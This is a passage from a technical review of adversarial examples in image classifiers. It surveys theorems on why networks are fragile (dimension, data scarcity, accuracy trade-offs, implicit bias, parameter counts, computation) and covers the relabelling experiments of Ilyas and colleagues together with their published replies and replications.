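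Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed instead that a smooth function generates every picture from d random numbers, each with a normal distribution. Let L be the function's Lipschitz constant. If the classifier gives no class more than half of the pictures, the share of pictures with a differently classified picture within distance η is at least

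1 − √(π/2) × e^(−η²/(2L²)).

For η = 2L, this is 83%. Fawzi and colleagues scale the pictures so that their typical length is about √d, where d is the number of independent ways in which pictures vary. If L is 1, a distance of 2L is a fifth of a picture's length when d is 100, but only a fiftieth when d is 10,000. This fraction depends on d, not on the number of pixels.

*Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) tested attacks on the best possible classifier for mathematical models of handwritten 0s and 6s. The images had 784 pixels throughout, but as the number of underlying dimensions rose from 1 to 10 to 100, the L2 change needed to fool the classifier on a sample digit fell from 22.6 to 11 to 7.

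Fawzi and colleagues' assumptions also imply that if two classifiers disagree on 5% of pictures, then at least 73% of pictures can be altered by a change of length 2L or less that changes both classifiers' answers. This guarantee is weaker than the transfer seen in experiments, where a change computed for one network also fools another.

### What human vision rules out

A theorem that holds for every classifier also holds for people. If natural images met its assumptions, a small change to most pictures would alter what a person sees in them. Fawzi and colleagues therefore think that either small changes can fool people too, or no smooth, high-dimensional generator describes natural images.

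People still recognise pictures after changes that fool ordinary networks almost every time, although comparisons with human vision show that people are not immune to adversarial examples. Human vision therefore does much better than the networks on changes of this size, so high dimension alone can't make the networks' weakness unavoidable. A change that alters a person's answer wouldn't count as adversarial anyway.

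Human vision also limits how far the theorems about imperfect classifiers apply. People misclassify some pictures too, so if photographs were spread out like points on a sphere, the pictures people get wrong would lie close to almost every photograph.

### Testing the assumptions on real images

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much of the cube real classes fill, using photographs of vegetable seeds and food, and pictures from ten image generators. For each class, they produced at least 30,000 varied copies of the originals and computed the volume of a box that enclosed the copies and was aligned with the directions in which they varied. Seed classes at 32 by 32 pixels filled on average about e^(−0.80 × 3,072) of the cube, or one part in 10¹⁰⁶⁷. At 96 by 96 pixels, the multiplier in the exponent rose from 0.80 to 2.91, so the exponent's magnitude grew faster than the number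 of pixels.

For classes this localised, Shafahi and colleagues' formula guarantees that adversarial examples exist only when the typical change to each value is about half the full brightness range or more. The volume estimates are rough, because the copies came from at most a few thousand originals per class, but the error would have to be enormous for the guarantee to cover small changes.

Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, and that one does exist if the classes are also far enough apart. Nobody has a practical way to check that separation for real photographs, so the theorems do not settle whether a robust classifier exists for them.

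Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore measured vulnerability directly. They shrank the same pictures to four resolutions and trained 192 networks, covering four designs with and without defences. For each network, they found the smallest mean squared change at which attacks succeeded on 90% of correctly classified pictures. The table converts their results for the most robust network at each resolution into the typical (root-mean-square) change per value, in steps out of 255:

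| Pictures | 64 × 64 pixels | 400 × 400 pixels | Fall in mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 15-fold |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 6-fold |
| Image generators | 2.2 | 0.4 | 23-fold |

Higher resolution made attacks easier on every dataset. Targeted attacks also became easier, and the extra change they needed over untargeted ones shrank.

The measured falls in mean squared change lie between two simple cases. If the pictures behaved like the enlarged MNIST digits, the mean squared change would not fall at all. If they filled the cube evenly, the L2 distance to another class would stay fixed while the number of pixels grew 39-fold, so the mean squared change would fall 39-fold.

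Vulnerability thus grows with dimension even though the theorems that would explain the growth do not apply. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is how geometry interacts with real data or how the networks are designed. Their experiment can't separate the two, because they used the same four network designs, all pretrained on other images, at every resolution.

### Networks with random weights

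Another group of theorems assumes almost nothing about the data and concerns networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. Daniely and Shacham (2020) proved that in most fully connected networks of this kind, a change of roughly

‖x‖ / √d

flips the answer, where ‖x‖ is the L2 length of the input and d is the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs, this is about 1.8% of the input's length, times a constant that the theory doesn't pin down. Their proof requires a fixed number of layers, each narrower than the last, and later work removed the condition on width.

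*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extended the result to convolutional networks, but the adversarial examples it guarantees can be farther from the original input, and it gives no method for finding them. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) reduced the distance to the same order as in the earlier result. They also proved that a single gradient step finds such an example with probability at least 95%.

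The core of their proof combines three facts that hold with high probability near the starting input. The network's output is no larger than some number a, and its sign gives the class. The gradient has a length of at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3. Moving 2a/C along the gradient, in the direction that reduces the size of the output, therefore changes the output by at least

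(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3,

which is more than a and so flips the sign. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers that do not widen much and a smooth activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input. This excludes ReLU, a common activation function with a sharp corner.

These networks are therefore almost linear near a given input, as Goodfellow and colleagues supposed. Tanay and Griffin's objection also doesn't hold here, because when the weights are random, the terms of the original score mostly cancel. The score therefore grows only with √n, while the effect of a deliberate change grows with n.

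These theorems, however, apply to untrained networks, which have not learned to classify anything correctly. Training should widen the margin by making the terms of the score agree with one another, but the theorems do not show by how much. Related proofs cover some trained two-layer networks, where the result depends on which of many possible solutions training tends to reach.

### Feature compression

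In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared neural networks with the best possible classifier for the same data. They concluded that a network's robustness can be as low as 1/√d of that classifier's, where d is the number of inputs, or about one fifty-fifth for 3,072 inputs. Their explanation is that a network uses only a small part of the difference between classes, so an attacker has to change only that part. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) had proposed a more general form of this explanation.

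Gao, Lu and colleagues' shorter paper, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026), sets out the main theorem. Each input is a random matrix multiplied by a list of d signs, each plus or minus 1. The last sign determines the class, and flipping it moves the input by twice the last column of the matrix, a distance of about 2√d. Even the closest inputs from opposite classes are at least a constant times √d apart.

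A linear network that gives exactly the right scores on all 2ᵈ inputs must ignore the other signs, so it can use only the part of the last column that is at right angles to all the other columns. The whole column is about √d long, but that part is only about 1 long. A change of constant size along it flips the answer, however large d is. A classifier that picked the class of the nearest input could withstand changes whose size grows with √d.

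The theorem covers only linear networks on this constructed data. For other networks, Gao and colleagues give a local approximation, in which the necessary change shrinks with the cosine of the angle between the direction the network uses and the direct route to the other class. They trained ten small networks with d = 12 on the constructed data, and the predicted shrinkage was close to the measured shrinkage in nine. The tenth did not meet a condition of the theory.

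They also report similar results on MNIST and ImageNet, but "root cause" is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The angle, much like Tanay and Griffin's tilt, measures how far a network's direction departs from the direct route. A linear network has no alternative to the fragile direction on the constructed data, but deep networks may have more robust directions available on photographs, and the theory does not explain why training would not select them.

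## Proofs about learning

Many networks can fit the same training images, and some may be far more robust than others. Several groups of theorems examine why training might still produce a fragile one. There may be too few examples, or the features that give the best accuracy may be easy to disturb. Gradient training may favour fragile solutions. The network may have too few parameters, or the learner may have too little time.

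### Too few examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes of random points in d dimensions. One class is centred at an unknown point μ and the other at −μ. Each example is its class centre plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The vector μ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size, and σ is a small constant times d^(1/4).

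A simple learner reverses the sign of every example from the second class, so that all the examples are noisy copies of μ, and averages them to get weights w. It labels a new point x by the sign of w · x. One example is enough for an error rate of 1% or less, but withstanding L-infinity perturbations of size up to ε takes a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. No learning algorithm can do much better, because with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, the expected error under attack is close to one half.

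The case of d = 3,072, σ = 4.5 and a centre whose coordinates are all 1 or −1 shows where the difference comes from. The right class leads by about 3,072 on average, however many examples the learner has. An attacker can reduce that lead by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With one example, the weights are mostly noise and their average absolute size is about 3.7, so an attack with ε = 0.5 reduces the lead by about 5,700. With 20 examples, the average size falls to about 1.2 and the same attack reduces the lead by only about 1,800.

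| Examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 1% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 71% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The effects of the noise mostly cancel on ordinary points but add up under attack, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about linear classifiers. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, so reducing it to the size of the signal takes about σ² examples, and σ² grows like √d.

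The proof that no algorithm can avoid this also suggests why adversarial examples transfer. Let z be the best estimate of the centre from the training data. If the attacker subtracts z from the points of one class and adds it to those of the other, nobody who has only the training data can tell the classes apart. With few training examples, z is small enough to fit within the attacker's budget, because the data are too noisy to justify a larger estimate. The same change therefore works against every learning method.

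The need for more data depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all exactly 1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST digits are also nearly two-valued, and adding a similar rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of training digits it needed for robustness. The step made no clear difference on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network fitted its training images even under attack but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) notes that Bhagoji and colleagues later extended the gap to other norms.

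*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, which may seem to contradict Schmidt and colleagues' result. The theorem concerns the number of examples that guarantees a low error whatever the distribution of the data. For linear classifiers, this number grows in proportion to d even without an attacker, so it runs to thousands when d is 3,072. Schmidt and colleagues' data are an easy special case, where ordinary learning takes one example and robust learning takes 20. Robustness can therefore require many more examples on particular data without raising the worst-case number by more than a constant factor.

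These guarantees also depend on the learning method and on how robust the classifier must be. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) suggests that adversarial training may not be enough for provable robustness, because it overfits severely. Bagging instead trains several predictors on random samples of the data and combines their votes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that for some problems, robustness requires no extra data if the classifier is allowed to fail on a tiny share of the permitted changes, although attackers search for those changes.

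### Accurate features that are easy to disturb

More data cannot help if the best features for ordinary accuracy are also the easiest to reverse. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed such a case in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals y with probability 95% and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = 3/√d.

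With d = 3,072, η is about 0.054, and a single weak feature gives the right label only 52% of the time. The average of all the weak features has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.018. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the right label 99.87% of the time.

The most accurate classifier adds up the evidence from every feature, measured in log odds. The reliable feature contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, towards the label it indicates. A weak feature with value x contributes 2ηx, and together the weak features contribute 18 on average towards the right label, with a standard deviation of 6. So when the reliable feature is wrong, the weak features usually outweigh it.

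An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 2η, about 0.11, can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then contribute 18 on average towards the wrong label. The attacker can't reverse the reliable feature, which would take a change of 2, but its contribution of 2.9 towards the correct label is too small to outweigh the weak features.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
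|---|---|---|
| Reliable feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Best combination of all features | 99.95% | 0.6% |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that the trade-off applies to every other classifier. If a classifier's clean accuracy is 1 − δ, its accuracy under this attack is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy is at most 76% accurate.

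Suppose an input's true label is 1 and its reliable feature is right. After the attack, it looks exactly like an unaltered input of class −1 whose reliable feature is wrong. Such misleading inputs make up 5% of the data, so a classifier that errs on 1% of all inputs can mislabel at most a fifth of them as 1. It must label the attacked inputs the same way, so it gives at most 20% of them their correct label, 1. Since the reliable feature is right 95% of the time, accuracy under attack is at most 95% of 20%, or 19%. Attacked inputs whose reliable feature was wrong cannot raise this limit.

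The calculation assumes that the distribution is fully known, so even unlimited data would not remove the trade-off. In nearly the same set-up, a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way gets over 99% accuracy on clean inputs but less than 1% under attack, while adversarial training gives 95% on both. Ordinarily trained classifiers all use the same weak features, so the attack transfers between classifiers trained on different samples.

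The conclusion depends on the reliable feature sometimes being wrong. If it were always right, a classifier could use it alone and be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge the objection that people seem to be both on photographs. They reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, and that networks may use fragile features even when a perfect robust classifier exists.

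### The bias of gradient training

When many settings of the weights fit the training data, gradient descent tends to reach some kinds of solution and not others, even if nobody tells it which to prefer. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias. For two-layer ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy on two classes, earlier theorems describe it precisely. Once the training loss is low enough, the weights keep growing, and their proportions approach a solution of the problem

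minimise ½‖W‖² while the right class leads by at least 1 on every training example,

where W is the list of all weights. The solution need not be the global minimum, but it must satisfy the standard conditions for one. The theorems assume that the training steps are infinitesimally small.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) worked out the consequences in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Their data form k clusters in d dimensions, with one label per cluster. The cluster centres have length √d and lie nearly at right angles to one another. The paper proves three things:

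- With at least k(ln d)² examples, every solution that training can approach classifies new points accurately.
- Some two-layer network is accurate and also withstands L2 changes up to √d/8.
- If each label covers a fixed share of the clusters, changes of order √(d/k) fool the trained network on nearly all new points, however wide it is.

A small example shows how a preference for small weights can produce fragility. Take 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, each shrunk to a point, with their centres at right angles to one another and 50 clusters per label. The centres are 141 apart, so no classifier can withstand changes larger than about 71 at every centre. A network reaches that limit with one neuron per cluster, each with a threshold that keeps it inactive unless the input is close to its cluster.

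Another network has only two neurons, one for each label, and each adds up the evidence from all 50 clusters with that label. This network also classifies every centre correctly with a lead of 1. But it responds to all 100 directions at once, so an attacker can flip the answer by spreading a total change of 10 across them. The robust network needs much larger weights to implement its thresholds. Dividing the weights between the layers to make ½‖W‖² as small as possible gives about 100 for the robust network and 0.14 for the two-neuron network.

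Frei and colleagues proved that every solution training can approach has this sensitivity to every cluster direction. The same change, apart from its sign, fools every such network on nearly every input. This matches the universal perturbations found in real networks, which work on many inputs, and the transfer of adversarial examples from one network to another.

The bias that prevents harmful overfitting thus also produces the fragility. Accuracy on these data does not require fragility, because a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is both accurate and robust if the clusters are tight. The network's design also matters. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof that gradient training with a different activation function learns robust classifiers for normally distributed clusters at right angles. Frei and colleagues'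 theorems also do not cover deeper networks or noisy labels.

### Directions the data never use

If a corner pixel is black (value 0) in every training picture, the first-layer weights attached to it keep their random starting values, because their gradients are proportional to the pixel's value and so are always zero. These weights have no effect on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make them affect the network's output by brightening the pixel.

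Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) generalised this in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They assumed that all the data lie in a flat subspace that leaves ℓ of the d dimensions unused, and that training changes only the first layer. At any point in the subspace, the gradient of the network's output along the unused directions then has a length of at least

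√(a × ℓ / 2d)

with high probability, where a is the share of neurons that are active.

For CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 95% of the variation. If the pictures lay entirely within those 216 dimensions and half the neurons were active, the gradient would have a length of at least 0.48. An L2 change of about 10 might then be enough to change the class of a picture with a score of 5. The picture would have an L2 length of about 55 if its values were around 1 in size.

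A large gradient at one point doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because the gradient may change as the input moves away from that point. Melamed and colleagues also proved that a single direction can flip the network's answer for any picture in the subspace. That proof requires many more unused dimensions than neurons. With the CIFAR-10 figures, it would cover a network of at most eight neurons, a restriction they attribute to their method of proof.

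Smaller starting weights and L2 regularisation are two simple ways to reduce the gradient. Lowering the starting variance from 1/d to 1/(2d²) limits the gradient to 1/√d, or 0.018 in this example. L2 regularisation shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including those that training on the data would leave unchanged. If each step removes 0.01% of a weight, reaching the same limit takes about 44,000 steps.

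In experiments on three-layer networks, smaller starting weights made attacks along the unused directions harder but had almost no effect on attacks within the data's subspace. The measures therefore remove only part of the fragility, and that part has nothing to do with how well the network generalises. Real photographs vary a little in nearly every direction, so even the weights for rarely used directions receive some training. Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries fits that case better.

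### Too few parameters

A network needs some capacity to fit its training data and more to fit them smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) measured smoothness in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose that a network with p parameters fits n noisy labels in d dimensions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their law is

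L ≥ √(nd/p).

The outline of the proof is short if the labels are random and equal to 1 or −1, and the inputs have a typical length of 1:

1. Concentration of measure keeps a smooth function close to its average at nearly all inputs. It therefore cannot take both values 1 and −1 often, and at least one of them has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. About half of the n examples have each label. The probability that one fixed function fits them all is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²).
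3. Rounding p parameters of limited size to a fine grid leaves about eᵖ different functions. The probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²).
4. This is negligible unless p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million:

| Parameters | Smallest possible L |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
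| 1.5 million | 10 |
| 154 million | 1 |

About 50,000 parameters are enough to fit 50,000 training points, since 50,000 equations generally need 50,000 unknowns. Fitting the points smoothly takes about 3,000 times as many. Bubeck and Sellke showed that this bound is nearly the best possible by placing a smooth bump of the right sign around each training point. For n points in d dimensions, this construction stores n(d + 1) numbers, which are the points' coordinates and labels.

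The law applies only when the labels are noisy and the network fits them more closely than the noise would allow a good predictor to. Without noise, a small, smooth function might fit the labels perfectly. Stopping training before the network fits the noise can also avoid the limit. The law also requires that the weights have a limited size and that the data show strong concentration or be a mixture of a modest number of groups that do.

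Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with adversarial training on MNIST, though they called the comparison highly speculative. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The law predicts between 1 and 10 million if the digits effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than any robustly trained network had at the time. That figure assumes an effective dimension in the thousands. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40, which would lower the requirement to roughly 560 million parameters, within the range of networks at the time.

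Recent work has extended the law and shown that it depends on the data. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) removed the limit on weight size for two-layer networks with ReLU and similar activations, though the resulting bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor. The proof uses the fact that sharp bends in different places cannot cancel one another, so a smooth network can have only mild bends, whatever its weights. The limit is still necessary for three-layer networks, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed some with enormous weights that violate the law. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives a version for classifiers, which also need about nd parameters to combine low training error with stable answers.

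*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) allows data with weaker concentration. The original bound still holds as long as the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithm, is at most 61 times the number of examples. Beyond that, the guarantee weakens to about n√d/p, and smooth fitting of CIFAR-10 would then require only about 2.8 million parameters. For some data, no stronger bound holds when parameters outnumber examples by an enormous factor. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* covers arbitrary data in a bounded region, and one of its bounds is √(n/p), which does not depend on d. The 3,000-fold difference between bare and smooth fitting therefore comes from the assumption about concentration, which nobody has verified for photographs.

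Training may not find a smooth solution even when a network has enough parameters for one. The trained networks that Frei and colleagues study stay fragile at any width. Peter also cites proofs that one simplified kind of network, with random, fixed first-layer weights, stays sensitive at any size.

Smoothness on noisy training data doesn't guarantee robustness on new images either. In *Does Order Matter*, More, Das and colleagues (2026) derived a gap between the error under attack on training examples and on new ones. Suppose the label noise has variance 0.25, a function fits every noisy label exactly, and an attacker can change its output by at most 0.1. Its squared error under attack is then at most 0.01 on the training examples but at least 0.25 on new ones, because the noise in new labels is unpredictable.

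### Too little computation

Learning a robust classifier can also be impractical even when one exists and the data are sufficient. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) constructs such a task, on which no efficient learner that uses the data only through approximate averages over examples does appreciably better than guessing. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues strengthened the result in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018). Their task has a classifier that tolerates changes about as large as the inputs, but an efficient way to learn the task would disprove a standard assumption in cryptography.

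Such a task could still look easy to an ordinary learner. Suppose that two classes differ by a pattern that nobody can recognise without a secret key, and that one extra pixel also reveals the class by being very slightly brighter or darker. An ordinary learner reaches perfect accuracy by using the pixel. An attacker can remove that difference in brightness with a tiny change, and the learner then has to find the secret pattern, although someone with the key could write a robust classifier immediately.

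Computationally hard problems can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes a classifier with adversarial examples that attackers with limited computation rarely find.

No one has shown that photographs resemble the hard tasks, and simpler data do not resemble them. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gives an algorithm for robust learning that is competitive with the best linear classifier and takes about as long as the fastest known non-robust method. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) explains that robust functions in general can be learned efficiently when the data are normally distributed, because their class boundaries have a small area. The learned classifier may still be fragile, though, and whether some robust functions can be learned efficiently only through fragile classifiers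 remains open.

### Fragility and generalisation

The theorems differ on whether an accurate and robust classifier exists, and on what it would take to get one:

| Result | Accurate and robust classifier exists? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | Yes | More examples, growing like √d |
| Tsipras and colleagues | No | Accepting lower clean accuracy |
| Frei and colleagues | Yes | Changing the training or the network design |
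| Bubeck and Sellke | Yes, with enough parameters | About nd parameters, which may not suffice |
| Bubeck, Lee and colleagues | Yes | Possibly an impractical amount of computation |

Of these proofs, only those by Tsipras and colleagues and by Frei and colleagues tie fragility to generalisation itself. In the data Tsipras and colleagues study, an attacker can reverse the same features that raise accuracy, so the conflict between accuracy and robustness is part of the data. Frei and colleagues show that one bias of training produces both good generalisation and fragility, but another training method could generalise well without the fragility. For Schmidt and colleagues, the conflict arises only when there are too few training examples, and for Bubeck and Sellke, only when the model has too few parameters.

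If robust accuracy is low mainly because of a shortage of data, adversarial training on enough extra images should bring it close to the clean accuracy of an ordinary network. But if photographs resemble Tsipras and colleagues' example, a gap will remain however many images the network sees.

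## Experiments on training data

Tsipras and colleagues studied artificial data in which an attacker can reverse the features that make a classifier accurate. Researchers can test whether photographs also contain such features by altering the training images, training a new network on them and checking what it has learned.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, ran the best-known experiments of this kind. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, which means that it predicts the label at least weakly. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every picture:

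average of [min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y × f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures, but its average correlation with the correct label becomes negative under attack. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' data are non-robust in this sense.

### Learning from wrong labels

Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an attack to isolate the fragile ones:

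1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class and ran 100 steps of targeted PGD, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the network give that class.
3. They labelled the altered picture with the target class.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures and labels alone, and tested it on ordinary test pictures with correct labels.

In one version, the target class was random. In the other, it was always the next class in the dataset's list, so every cat became a "deer" and every dog a "frog". A person looking at this second training set would think that every label was wrong. The researchers also ran both versions on a nine-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 3:

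| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The next-class result is more striking because everything a person can see in those images suggests the wrong class.

A simplified case with two classes shows why. Suppose cats and dogs differ in shape and in a faint texture, and a small change to an image can reverse only the texture. The attack gives every cat a dog's texture, and the researchers label the altered images "dog". A new network trained on them can learn that both cat shapes and dog textures mean "dog". On an ordinary cat, the shape now leads to the wrong answer and the texture to the right one, so the network is right only if it relies more on texture.

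If the attack had exploited a meaningless quirk of the original network, the new network would have learned to look for that quirk, which is no help on ordinary pictures. Its rule about shapes would have given wrong answers, pushing its accuracy below chance. An accuracy of 43.7% therefore means that the faint changes contain patterns that predict the class of ordinary pictures.

A control experiment supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the changes on an adversarially trained network, which relies less on fragile patterns, the new network gave the right class for 5.8% of test pictures and the next class for 65.5%. When the changes came from the ordinary network, the new network gave the next class for 16.2%.

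The result may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar pictures learn many of the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features fools all of them. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class pictures, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The better a design learned from those pictures, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of that design. Five designs is a small sample, but the theory that adversarial examples are quirks of one network would not predict this pattern.

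### Removing the fragile features

If fragile patterns in the data cause the weakness, ordinary training on pictures without them should produce a more robust network. To make such pictures, Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and let g(x) be the list of numbers in its last layer before the scores. For each training picture x, they started from another picture chosen at random and adjusted it by gradient descent to minimise

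‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂,

where x_r is the adjusted picture. They gave x_r the label of x. The features that the robust network uses then match the label, while any others are left over from the random starting picture and are no guide to it. For comparison, they built a "non-robust" set in the same way from an ordinary network.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
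|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original set | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original set | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller perturbation budget, so the vulnerability to adversarial examples doesn't come from the training method alone. But the network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one.

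The robustness that networks gain from training on a robust dataset nearly disappears under L-infinity attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used standard training on a robust dataset built from an L-infinity-robust network. The resulting networks had a robust accuracy of 3.5% under AutoAttack at 4/255. They conclude that the data are not the only source of the vulnerability.

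### Replies and replications

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment on the experiments. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each reproduced the relabelling result, and that no attempt at replication failed.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that robust features might leak into the random-class pictures. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature averages 0 among pictures labelled "cat" before the attack and +0.1 afterwards, and a network can learn from that small shift. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test pictures after training on the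 random-class set, but only 6.8%, below chance, after training on the next-class set. Robust features therefore probably account for part of the 63.3% accuracy from the random-class set, but Goh found no sign that they contribute to the 43.7% from the next-class set.

Eric Wallace, another commenter, trained new networks on an earlier network's mistakes on its own training pictures, or on its answers to pictures from an unrelated dataset. The new networks still learned to classify real test pictures. This suggests that the relabelling experiment may be another way of copying a network through its answers. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that such copying works only if the answers reflect features that generalise. For example, a network might label a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green backgrounds. A second network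 that learns to associate green with frogs will classify some real frogs correctly.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made the strongest case against a purely feature-based account by constructing adversarial examples that contain no useful feature. He minimised

L(f, x, target class) + average of L(fᵢ, x, true class),

where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are ten networks of the same design, trained from other random starting weights. The resulting change fools f but leaves the other ten correct. He then repeated the next-class experiment with a budget of 8/255:

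| Measure | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on relabelled pictures: right class on ordinary pictures | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on relabelled pictures: next class on ordinary pictures | 40.4% | 75.9% |

His examples fooled the attacked network almost every time, but they did not transfer, and a network trained on them learned only the false rule that cats are deer. The column for ordinary PGD also qualifies the original finding. Fragile features still raised accuracy well above chance, but under this budget the new network classified images by their visible content more often.

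Nakkiran also built a dataset in which, he argues, no fragile feature predicts the class. Each picture is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with pixel noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that uses only overall brightness can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per value. But after a network was trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test picture. The network was still robust after one pass through the data. It became fragile by fitting the wrong labels, which requires the output to change sharply over short distances, as in Bubeck and Sellke's law.

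Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so correcting a network's other faults will not remove every adversarial example. They also think Nakkiran's attack supports their account of transfer, because the examples that did not transfer also taught a new network nothing useful.

### How common each kind is

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got accuracies of 62.0% when relabelling to random classes and 33.4% when relabelling to the next class. They then estimated how many ordinary adversarial examples are bugs, which exploit a quirk of one network rather than a feature of the data.

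For each network under attack, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights. They measured how much an adversarial change altered the average output of those four, and divided this by the typical difference between real pictures of the two classes. A score of 1 means that the four networks respond as if the picture had changed class. A score near 0 means that the change affects little besides the attacked network. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1:

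| Budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Bugs are common at very small perturbation budgets, but at the usual budget of 8/255, nearly all successful attacks on an ordinary network change features that other networks also use.

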